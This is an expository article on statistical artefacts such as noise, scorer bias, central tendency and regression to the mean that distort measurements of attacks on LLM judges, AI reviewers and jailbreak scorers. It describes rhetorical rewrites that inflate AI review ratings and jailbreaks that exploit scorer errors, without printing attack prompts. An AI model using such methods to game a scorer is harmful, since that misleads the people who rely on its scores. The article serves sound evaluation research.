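# Statistical artefacts in measuring attacks on automated scoring systems

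## What counts as a successful attack on an automated scorer?

An automated scorer is a system that reads a text and returns a score or verdict without a human marker. Essay-grading software did this long before chatbots. Today the scorer is often a general-purpose language model given the text and written marking instructions, an arrangement known as "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples plus an evaluation context (instructions, criteria and sometimes worked examples) and returns a score, label or ranking. Instructions that fix a lowest and a highest score, such as 1 and 10 or fail and pass, form a bounded rubric.

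People have reasons to push automated scores up, and researchers test how easy that is. The usual test is to score a text, change it, score it again, and see whether the score moved. But scores also move when no attack has worked. Some of the movement is an artefact, meaning an effect of how the experimenters took, selected or analysed the scores. Separating artefacts from real weaknesses in the scorer requires a careful definition of "success".

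Bounded rubrics differ considerably between fields. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each essay gets 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, on each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1000, and one of the analyses uses a pass mark of 600. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models rate 120 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, where a rating of 6 means a paper is acceptable.

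The third example is a judge of harmful answers, which reads another AI system's answer and decides whether that system complied with a dangerous request. A common rubric comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and 1 to 5 for convincingness (c), and its score is (s + c − 2)/8, which ranges from 0 to 1. An answer with s = 3 and c = 4 scores 0.625. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for success at 0.5, so this answer would count as a successful attack.

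### Three ways to measure the movement

A perturbation is any change to the scored input, hostile or not. An attack is a perturbation meant to move the score without the change in quality that would justify it. The baseline score is the score of the unaltered input, and the score shift is the perturbed input's score minus the baseline score.

A study can report the mean score shift, the share of items whose score rose, or the share that crossed a pass mark. Papers may call either share the "attack success rate", and the rate depends heavily on the exact rule used.

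Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks on judges that typically score from 1 to 10. They divide the score shift by ten, then subtract any change in the text's quality, as estimated by a separate automatic metric. The attack counts as a success on an item if the result is above zero. This is a low bar, because an attack succeeds even if the judge returns the same score twice and the quality metric happens to drop by 0.02.

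Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, set a higher threshold. They studied graders that mark student code against a 100-mark rubric, and they count an attack as successful if it produces an unjustified increase of more than 15%. They also report the average uplift, and the most robust grader depends on which measure is used. Gemma-3 had the lowest mean success rate (0.239) but an average uplift of about 3.43. Llama-3.2 had an average uplift of only 0.11, partly because rises and falls cancelled out. One attack lowered its marks by about 24 on average. Both measures use the mark that the rubric justifies as the baseline, rather than the grader's own score before the attack, so a grader that was already too lenient looks as though it had been attacked.

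The two measures differ even more sharply with AI reviewers. When Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 rewrote papers to present them more favourably, the mean rating from the reviewer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rose by 0.233, and the share of papers rated 6 or higher rose by 1.67 percentage points. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the mean rose by only 0.092, but the share rose by 10.83 points. Li and colleagues' breakdown by starting score explains this. It implies that Gemini had rated only two of the 120 originals below 6, so the share could rise by at most 1.67 points. GPT-5.5 had rated about half of the originals below 6.

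(These are net shares: a paper that drops below 6 cancels one that climbs above it. A study that counts only the upward crossings will get a bigger number out of the same data.)

### Three claims that one number can seem to support

Suppose a study reports that an attack succeeded on 60% of items. A reader might take that as support for any of these:

- **Higher score:** this text received a higher score after the change than before it.
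- **Attack effect:** this attack raises the expected score by more than a neutral change would.
- **Undeserved rise:** the score went up although the quality did not.

The scores before and after the attack are enough to settle the higher-score claim. The attack-effect claim is about an expected value, so testing it requires many items and a comparison, ideally with a neutral rewrite. This is a control perturbation that changes the text as much as the attack does but is not meant to change the score. Testing the undeserved-rise claim requires a judgement of quality from a source other than the scorer under test.

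Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a similar distinction for comparisons between attacks. In their hypothetical case, a new attack succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. These figures are indisputable as a description of those particular runs. Calling the new attack "superior" requires an inference about cases outside the experiment, and an assumption that the quantity being estimated is a sensible meaning of "superior". More data helps with the inference but not with the assumption.

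An attack effect can occur without an undeserved rise, and vice versa. An author who clarifies a confusing methods section may well gain more than a neutral rewrite would bring, which is an attack effect, but the rise is deserved. A text that scores higher the second time only by chance has an undeserved rise but no attack effect.

In the AI-reviewer study, rewriters took each paper and changed one feature of the writing in two opposite directions, for instance by putting more or less emphasis on the reported evidence. Averaged over all conditions, more emphasis changed the rating by +0.289 and less emphasis by −0.303. Both versions are rewrites of the same paper, so rewriting alone cannot explain the gap between them. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, but it doesn't show how much either version would gain over a neutral rewrite.

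The evidence that the rises were undeserved is weaker. Li and colleagues instructed the rewriters to preserve methods, values and findings, but their automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, labels and code. The claim therefore depends on the rewriters having followed that instruction. Li and colleagues also accept that clear exposition legitimately counts in a review.

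### The scorer as target and the scorer as instrument

For a student who wants a better mark, fooling the scorer is the whole aim. The judge-attack study by Li and colleagues describes this kind of attacker as an authorised submitter who can alter their own submission, but not the judge's instructions or parameters. This attacker wants a false positive, meaning a high score or a "success" verdict for an item that does not deserve it.

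In jailbreak research, the scorer has a different role. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the scorer reads the response to determine whether the model complied. The scorer is a measuring instrument here, so a false positive is a measurement error: the model under attack may not have answered the request at all.

The error can be large. Nguyen and colleagues tried one class of attack on 150 combinations of request and model. The success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword method, which counts any response free of listed refusal phrases. It was 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model using the StrongREJECT rubric. They point out that this disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong. But they also read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only restated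 the request in English, which isn't success in any useful sense.

If the true success rate is α, the rate that a study should expect to report from one response per request is

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the scorer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of real failures that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half of the time on each of two systems and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The scorer makes errors equally often on both systems, but more of its errors on the first system are false positives.

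A scorer can also get the overall success rate nearly right while misjudging many individual answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers with human labels. In one data set of 330 answers, humans had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The scorer from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right on 85.5% of the answers, but only 64.7% of its "success" verdicts were correct. Those percentages imply 55 correct verdicts of success, 30 false ones and 18 misses. The scorer would therefore report a success rate of 26%, close to the 22% from the human labels, but its verdicts would be an unreliable guide to which attacks worked.

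Some jailbreak methods unintentionally attack the scorer that measures them, because they use its verdicts to guide their search or to pick the best of many responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared scorers with human labels and found that many attacks owe part of their reported success to the scorer's mistakes.

There is also some disagreement about what the instrument should measure. The human labellers in that study used a scale from 1 to 5, counted 3 and above as harmful, and ignored whether the instructions in an answer would work. StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer is. A confident recipe that fails in practice is a success on the labellers' scale but arguably an empty jailbreak under StrongREJECT. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems connected to outside tools, concludes that reports should state the scoring method used for each attack.

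### A model of the score

A simple model makes it possible to put numbers on all this:

observed score = lasting score + repeat noise + wording noise, then rounded and cut off at the limits of the scale.

Repeat noise is the variation in score when the scorer processes the same input more than once. Wording noise is the variation in score across versions of a text that differ in wording but not in quality. The lasting score is the average over many scorings and many equally good wordings.

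The lasting score need not be the *deserved* score, because it can contain a stable bias. In the essay study, twelve models marked the same essays. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 points below it. Repeated marking does not remove this bias. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured a smaller bias by having a model complete ten-item checklists for short answers constructed so that the correct marks were known. The model accepted 10.4% of the absent items and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so it was too generous by about half an item per answer.

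A constant bias cancels out of a score shift, at least away from the limits of the scale. A grader that is 100 points too harsh both before and after the change still gives the right difference. But the bias does affect the share of texts that cross a pass mark, because it changes how many start just below the mark.

In these terms, an attack on a scorer raises the lasting score by changing the bias, while the quality stays the same. The higher-score claim is about observed scores, which include noise. The attack-effect claim is about the change in the lasting score, compared with the change under a neutral rewrite. The undeserved-rise claim is about how much of that change is bias and how much is quality.

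The model simplifies by treating the noise as equally large for every text, which is probably false. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two language models which of two answers was better, repeating each question 50 times. The verdict never changed on roughly three in ten questions, while on a few the verdicts split almost evenly.

### The running example

In this example, a scorer gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and the pass mark is 6. Before rounding, the scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The correlation between a text's score and that of its neutral rewrite is 0.7. This is a reliability (a correlation between two scorings of the same items) for *reworded* texts, so it reflects both kinds of noise.

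If the noise in the two scorings is independent and equally large, the correlation equals the lasting scores' share of the variance. The total variance is 1.5² = 2.25, of which 70% (1.575) comes from the lasting scores and 30% (0.675) from the noise. Taking square roots gives standard deviations of 1.25 for the lasting scores and 0.82 for the noise.

The 0.7 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Sunkavalli estimated that, under exact repeats, a single scoring had a reliability of at least 0.80 for nine of the twelve essay graders, and that the other three needed the average of two scorings to reach that level. Wording noise adds to the noise from exact repeats. If exact repeats correlated at 0.84 in the running example, repeat noise would have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √0.16 = 0.60, leaving √(0.675 − 0.36) = 0.56 for wording noise.

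The correlation of 0.7 depends on both the scorer and the batch of texts. If the noise stays at 0.82 but the spread of the lasting scores is halved, the correlation drops to 0.37. In simulation, Zhu found that a related coefficient likewise rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied, while the scorer's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

Suppose we give every text a neutral rewrite, with no attack, and score it again. The mean score shift is zero, but the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.82 × √2 = 1.16. After rounding, about 34% of the texts therefore score at least one point higher, and just as many score lower. About 12% of all texts go from fail to pass. Since only 37% failed the first time, a study that tested its attack only on failing texts would see about a third of them pass even if the attack had no effect.

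## How much do automated scores vary when quality has not changed?

The running example assumes repeat noise with a standard deviation of 0.60 points and wording noise of 0.56. Repeat noise is easy to measure by scoring the same text again. Measuring wording noise requires a second text of equal quality, and there is much less evidence on it. The example also assumes a single scorer that never changes. Real studies use different scorers, and the companies that host them update the models, sometimes during an experiment.

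### Repeat noise

In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had language models review ten conference papers ten times each, giving a rating from 1 to 10 each time. The ratings of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.85 with GLM4.7 and 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The example's 0.60 is therefore realistic for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but too low for the other two models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the difference between two reviews of the same paper would have a standard deviation of 1.24 × √2 = 1.75 points.

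Much of this noise is avoidable. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Sunkavalli marked the essays at temperature 0.7 and then re-marked some of them at 0. Depending on the model, the higher temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance across repeats.

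The variation that remains at temperature 0 can still matter. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) ran a preregistered test, fixing their criteria before they collected the data. (This Zhu did not write the checklist study.) They sent a model 100 requests to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, then sent byte-identical requests a day later. Their criterion was that 99% of the rankings should be unchanged, but only 78% were.

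In a follow-up, repeats agreed 80.5% of the time on the same day and 80.0% on different days, so the delay did not cause the disagreement. Agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers. One plausible cause of the disagreement is that servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch can slightly change how numbers are rounded. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on a private server with software designed to prevent this. The repeated rankings differed 1.3% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.8% when it was busy. This shows that batching can produce instability of this size, but not that it explains the instability of the commercial services.

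For ordinary scores, the 78% figure overstates the problem. The top-ranked solution was the same in 95 of the 100 repeats, and 98.6% of pairwise orderings matched. Many solutions were practically tied, so a tiny change in score could swap two of them. In an earlier part of the project, the model's estimated probability that a solution was correct typically changed by less than 0.01 between repeats, but the rankings based on those probabilities had a median correlation of only 0.40.

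A pass mark can magnify noise in the same way. If a text scores just below the mark, a tiny change in the score turns a fail into a pass. A study that counts crossings should therefore measure how often unchanged texts cross the mark, as well as how far their scores move.

### Why a perfectly repeatable scorer can still be noisy

A scorer with no repeat noise gives a text the same score every time, but it can give different scores to equally good texts. Suppose an essay has five equally good wordings, and the scorer gives them 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Swapping one wording for another can then change the score, and the standard deviation across the five is 0.63.

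In the running example, removing all repeat noise would raise the correlation between exact repeats to 1, but the correlation between a text and its neutral rewrite only to 1.575/(1.575 + 0.315) = 0.83.

Averaging repeated scores removes only the errors that differ between repeats, so any error common to all of them remains. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked language models several times which of two answers was better and took the majority verdict. With a small Qwen3 model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The votes mostly repeated the same mistakes, with errors correlating across repeats at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. These shared errors could be wording noise or bias, and further repeats cannot distinguish the two.

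*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) shows the contrast between identical and merely equivalent texts most clearly. Its title refers to the current that a light sensor produces in the dark. The study showed a judge the same answer twice, side by side, and counted how often it preferred one copy instead of declaring a tie. The main test used 102 answers from a public benchmark, two judges and two versions of the instructions. Neither judge preferred a copy in any of the 102 trials under either version. Of two further judges, one also never preferred a copy, and the other did so twice under one set of instructions. Zero out of 102 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, but a larger test with another judge found no preferences in 485 pairs under either set of instructions.

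(Blank inputs are a trap here. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B tied on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but stated a preference on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only ones. Pooling them gives a dark-current rate of 67%, which says nothing about how the model handles real text.)

That earlier experiment also included 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same number of checklist requirements. All three judges had scored every pair of identical ordinary texts as a tie, but on these pairs they preferred one answer in 100%, 99% and 26% of calls.

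Some of that variation comes from the order of the answers rather than their wording. Usami and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs. A mid-sized Qwen model did so in 32 pairs, but in 27 it chose the same text both times, which means it was responding to content or wording. The largest Qwen model never favoured the same text in both orders. No one independently checked that the paired answers were equally good, so some of the 27 preferences may have been justified.

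Usami and colleagues avoided this last problem by using computer code. They built 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but gave the same output on every permitted input, which a computer can verify by checking every input. Three judges, told to ignore style, rated every pair a tie. Differences in wording can therefore add very little noise when the criterion is exact. Essays and research papers have no such criterion. The judges could also declare a tie when a difference was small, which a scorer on a 1-to-10 scale cannot do.

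Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, studied a case closer to essay grading. They paraphrased school essays and had four models score them from 1 to 6. Each test used only ten essays, and in the worst case Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to four of the ten paraphrases. The expected score was the one the essay was supposed to get, not the one the model gave the original, so the model may have made the same errors on the originals. Changes to spacing and layout, which leave every word as it was, produced the lowest average results on two of the three benchmarks where they were tested.

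Repeating both wordings separates the two kinds of noise more cleanly. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge assessed each item four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. Subtracting the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings gives the effect of the rewording alone. Rewording reduced agreement most on ratings from 1 to 5, by about three times as much as on any of the yes-or-no and two-way choices.

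When repeat noise is high, this design can make a judge look insensitive to wording, because its repeat runs already disagree so often that rewording can lower agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion where a judge's repeat runs agree less than 90% of the time. They reworded the instructions and left the scored text unchanged, whereas an attack study normally keeps its instructions fixed. Their numbers therefore don't apply to wording noise in the scored text, but the four-way design does.

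### Differences between scorers and between versions

Sunkavalli's essay study gives the most complete breakdown of score variation. It was a preregistered audit of 110,571 calls to twelve models, covering the 977 Brazilian essays and 1,400 English ones. Every model scored every Brazilian essay three times at temperature 0.7, so the variance can be divided among its sources. The standard deviations below are the square roots of Sunkavalli's variance estimates, in points on the 0-to-1000 scale.

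| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, within the same essay question | 56.7% | 117 |
| Essay question | 3.5% | 29 |
| Scorer (general harshness) | 16.7% | 64 |
| Scorer and essay combined | 14.3% | 59 |
| Scorer and essay question combined | 1.0% | 16 |
| Repeat noise | 7.8% | 43 |

The "scorer and essay combined" row covers cases where one model scores a particular essay higher than that model's general harshness and the other models' marks would predict. This effect persists across repeats and is larger than repeat noise. Some of it is presumably wording noise, but each essay existed in only one wording, so the audit cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the essay's merits. For the same reason, the essay variance at the top of the table includes any wording noise that all the models share.

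The average marks of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with a single pair of people tends to exaggerate the difference, but on a matched measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

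Harshness also depends on the task and the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the models' ranking by harshness barely changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual comparison, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores overall but 43.8% on summaries. One judge, Gemma 27B, was unusually harsh with bare instructions but not with the other prompting strategies.

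A new version of a model is, for measurement purposes, a different scorer. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in harshness every time:

- Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5: +45 points
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6: −133
- Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6: −19
- Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite: +125
- Llama 3.3 to Llama 4: −71

All five were larger than random sign changes in the essay-by-essay differences would produce. They had no consistent direction, even within one company's models. Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that harshness would shift but agreement would not. All the comparisons ran on one hosting platform, so the results include the effects of any changes in how it served the models.

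If a researcher scored the original essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the attacked ones with Sonnet 4.6, an attack with no effect would appear to lower scores by 133 points, or to raise them by 133 if the versions were swapped. Scoring original and attacked texts in alternation guards against this. Re-scoring a fixed set of texts at intervals can at least reveal the problem. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

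### Central tendency

Central tendency is a bias toward scoring near the middle of the scale, so repeating the score doesn't remove it. It also shrinks real differences, which lowers the reliability just as a less varied batch of texts does. If the scorer in the running example reported only 0.6 of every true difference and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would drop from 0.70 to 0.46.

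Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested for this tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, using a clinical test in which patients draw a clock face and clinicians score it from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The benchmark had about 100 drawings at each level. At temperature 0, GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. Yet 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score, so its agreement looked excellent by the usual measure. Adding 30 scored examples to the instructions raised the share of 5s it scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s only from 35% to 41%.

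The raw counts may overstate this effect. At either end of the scale, an error can only go towards the middle. Human scores also contain errors, and a drawing with an extreme human score probably deserves, on average, a slightly less extreme one. A conventional image classifier trained on human scores from the same source also erred towards the middle in 25.6% of cases, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. That difference is better evidence of a tendency specific to GPT-5 than the raw counts are.

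GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first figure that GPT-5 can use the top score but tends to withhold it. A cautious rater who could tell the drawings apart would save the fives for the best of them, so GPT-5 may also have had trouble distinguishing a 4 from a 5.

Sunkavalli has a better check for errors in the human scores. On the Brazilian essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human mark for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest fifth, which looks like extreme central tendency. The English essays had two independent raters, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one rater's scores and compare the models' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained on two of the four sets of essays, disappeared on another and reversed on the last. Central tendency is therefore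 real for some tasks, but a study that sorts texts by a single noisy score will exaggerate it.

Similar caution applies to AI reviewers. *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues) compared human and AI ratings of 400 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The AI ratings came from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now old models. The models mostly used scores from 3 to 7, while the human averages ranged from 1 to 9. On the ICLR papers, the standard deviation was 1.33 for the humans and between 0.83 and 1.11 for the models. On the NeurIPS papers, it was 0.97 for the humans and higher for two of the three models.

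The models' ratings also failed to separate accepted from rejected papers in 15 of 24 comparisons, while the human ratings separated them every time. But the human ratings had an advantage, because the conferences used them in deciding which papers to accept.

### What reliability coefficients leave out

Researchers often sum up a scorer's consistency in one number between 0 and 1. Its meaning depends on what they allowed to vary. The number leaves out wording noise if only the repeats varied, and it leaves out the scorer's bias if the scorer stayed the same throughout.

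Zhu demonstrates this with KR-20, a coefficient for checklists of yes-or-no items. It measures whether the items tend to rise and fall together across answers. In its standardised form it is

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where K is the number of items and ρ is their average correlation. Zhu's checklists had ten items with an average correlation of 0.098, which gives 0.52. The quality of the marking does not enter the formula except through its effect on ρ. Computed from the model's verdicts, the coefficient was 0.5223. Computed from the known correct verdicts, it was 0.5231. So a perfect marker would also have had a "reliability" of 0.52, and anyone who blamed the model for the low figure would have been wrong.

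Errors can even raise KR-20. Zhu calculated that it would have averaged 0.47 if the model's errors had been independent. The real errors clustered within questions and answers, which made the items look more consistent and resulted in a KR-20 of 0.52.

The same thing can happen with the dependability index, a coefficient designed for pass marks. With a pass mark of four items out of ten, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were correct 96.1% of the time. Its index was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the perfect marker. The model scored higher because the index is based on squared distances from the pass mark and does not count wrong decisions.

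Correlation with human or correct scores is a more useful check, but it doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Zhu's model correlated with the correct totals at 0.92 and still overscored answers by about half an item on average. In the essay audit, all twelve models correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the 219-point spread in harshness. A scorer's correlation therefore tells a researcher almost nothing about how many essays start out just below the pass mark.

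### Which noise an attack study has to estimate

To show that one revised text scores higher than its original, a study only needs to account for repeat noise, which is the variation in scores when the same text is scored again. It can do this by scoring both texts many times and comparing the averages. To show that the attack raises scores in general, the study also needs to account for wording noise, which is the variation in scores between differently worded texts of the same quality, because applying the attack again would produce a different text.

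*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), a study of revisions that change only how a paper is presented, measured "natural scoring variance" from the differences between three AI reviews of each paper. It reports that the effect of the attack far exceeded this variance. Differences between reviews of the same text reflect only repeat noise, so the comparison is lenient, though the effect may well be large enough to survive a stricter one.

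In the running example, suppose each score is the average of three scorings. Repeat noise then contributes a variance of 0.36/3 = 0.12 to each average, and wording noise contributes its full 0.315. A researcher who looked only at the repeats would expect the score shift of a harmless rewrite to have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.12) = 0.49, but the real figure is √(2 × 0.435) = 0.93. With a hundred scorings of each text, the averages would be more precise, but the underestimate would be worse, because the expected figure would fall to 0.08 while the real one would still be 0.80.

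An attack study therefore has to estimate how much the score varies between a text and its neutral rewrites, using one version of one scorer. That variation includes repeat noise and wording noise. Whether the attack works on more than one scorer is a separate question, which requires testing several.

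## Why do low scores rise and high scores fall after any change to the input?

In the running example, a neutral rewrite leaves the batch's average score at 6. But texts that scored low the first time tend to score higher the second time, and texts that scored high tend to score lower. This movement toward the average is called regression to the mean. It happens whenever the two scores are imperfectly correlated, even without an attack or any change in quality.

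### Where the movement comes from

Take a text that scored 3, which is 3 points below the mean. Its lasting score may be low, or the noise may have gone against it, and usually it is some of each. Lasting scores make up 70% of the variance in this example, so on average 70% of the shortfall (2.1 points) is lasting and 30% (0.9 points) is noise. The second scoring keeps the lasting part and draws new noise, which averages zero. The expected second score is therefore 6 − 2.1 = 3.9. In general,

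expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean).

A text that scored 9 has an expected second score of 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 8.1. Individual texts scatter around these expected scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.7²) = 1.07, so about one in five of the texts that scored 3 will score even lower the second time.

The formula assumes that both sets of scores have the same mean and the same spread. If they differ, it becomes

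expected second score = second mean + correlation × (second SD / first SD) × (first score − first mean),

where SD is the standard deviation.

The effect also appears when the two scorings are compared in reverse order. Texts that score 9 on the *second* scoring averaged 8.1 on the first. So the scores are not converging over time. The spread of the whole batch stays at 1.5 because other texts replace those that leave the extremes.

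The term "regression" comes from the study of heredity. Galton (1886), in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying the women's heights by 1.08. On average, the children's heights were two-thirds as far from the population mean as the average height of their two parents. Galton thought this happened because children also inherit from remote ancestors, who are average on the whole.

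But Galton also read the same table from children to parents, and found that the parents of an unusually tall man were, on average, only one-third as far from the mean as he was. Parents don't inherit height from their children, so dilution cannot explain this. An imperfect correlation explains both results. The average height of two parents varies less than the height of one person, by a factor of √2, so the second formula gives correlation × √2 when predicting children from parents and correlation / √2 when predicting parents from children. With a correlation of 0.47, these are about two-thirds and one-third.

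Galton also argued that careless measurement could not explain the results. Regression to the mean can occur without measurement error, because children really do differ in height from their parents. Anything that lowers the correlation between the first and second values produces it.

People have long misread this effect. Kelly and Price (2005) recount how Secrist concluded in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933) that all companies were converging towards mediocrity. Hotelling pointed out the error the same year, but other prominent economists later repeated it.

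(Some authors use the term more loosely. *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) applies it to AI graders that gave 3 or 4 to essays that human raters had marked 5 or 6. Noise in the human marks would cause some of that, but so would central tendency.)

### Testing an attack only on rejected texts

Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, note that the effect becomes more noticeable when measurement error is larger, and when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its baseline value. An attack study can easily choose its texts this way. An attacker has little to gain from a text that has already passed, so it seems natural to test the attack on the texts that failed.

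Ordinary revision workflows select in the same way. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes one in which a judge scores outputs from 0 to 5, and only those below the acceptance threshold of 4 go back to be revised and scored again. The average score of the revised outputs would tend to rise even if the revisions were worthless.

The size of the built-in rise follows from the shape of the bell curve. Suppose a researcher keeps only the texts that scored below 5, before rounding. The cut-off is (5 − 6)/1.5 = −0.67 standard deviations from the mean. About 25% of a normal distribution lies below that point, and the height of the curve there is 0.319. The average shortfall of the selected texts is the standard deviation times the height divided by the share:

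1.5 × 0.319 / 0.252 = 1.90 points.

Their average first score is therefore 4.10. Noise accounts for 30% of the shortfall, so the average rises by 0.3 × 1.90 = 0.57 on rescoring. The stricter the selection, the larger the rise:

| Texts selected | Share of the batch | Average first score | Average second score | Built-in shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 50% | 4.80 | 5.16 | +0.36 |
| Below 5 | 25% | 4.10 | 4.67 | +0.57 |
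| Below 4 | 9% | 3.30 | 4.11 | +0.81 |
| Above 7 | 25% | 7.90 | 7.33 | −0.57 |

Testing only low-scoring texts also inflates the success rate. If any rise counts as a success, an attack with no effect succeeds on half of the whole batch, but on about 70% of the texts that started below 5.

Researchers can partly correct for this by scoring the rejected texts again before the attack and using the new score as the baseline. In the running example, repeat noise makes up 16% of the variance and wording noise 14%. Rescoring the unchanged texts raises their average by 0.16 × 1.90 = 0.30, so the new baseline already includes that rise. The other 0.27 comes from wording noise and would still be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

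Selection also matters when a study tests every text but groups the results by starting score. In the AI-reviewer study by Li and colleagues, the papers with the lowest original ratings were rated higher after unfavourable rewriting as well as favourable. Regression to the mean predicts a rise in both cases, though it may not account for the whole rise.

### Plotting the score shift against the baseline score

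If a researcher plots each text's score shift against its baseline score to see which texts are most vulnerable, the line will probably slope downwards. Noise alone produces such a slope, so the slope doesn't by itself show that the attack works best on weak texts. The baseline score appears on both axes, so if noise lowers a text's baseline by one point, it also raises the score shift by one point.

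According to *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025), if the treatment moves every item equally, apart from random variation, the slope of score change against baseline score is minus the noise's share of the variance in the baseline scores. In the running example the slope is −0.3, so a text that starts one point lower gains 0.3 points more on average, even with no attack.

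The correlation between shift and baseline is also negative. With equal spreads it is −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two scorings. This gives −0.39 for r = 0.7 and −0.71 if the two scores are unrelated. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) derives the −0.71 result for medical measurements. A scorer that assigned random numbers would therefore appear to show a stronger effect than a consistent one.

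Medical researchers have already made this mistake. According to Chiolero and colleagues, many trials of blood-pressure drugs found that patients with the highest initial pressure improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under statistical analysis that seemed appropriate.

In 1962, P. D. Oldham proposed plotting the change against the average of the first and second measurements, rather than the first measurement alone. Noise in the first measurement then lowers the correlation and noise in the second raises it, so the two effects cancel if the noise is equally large in both. The covariance between the change and the sum of the two scores equals the variance of the second score minus the variance of the first. Oldham's method therefore tests whether the spread of the scores has changed, and equal noise in both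 measurements does not change it.

This works less well than it seems to. Chiolero and colleagues point out that the spread can also grow because individuals respond differently to a treatment, even if their responses are unrelated to their starting values. An attack that helps some texts and harms others at random would widen the spread in this way.

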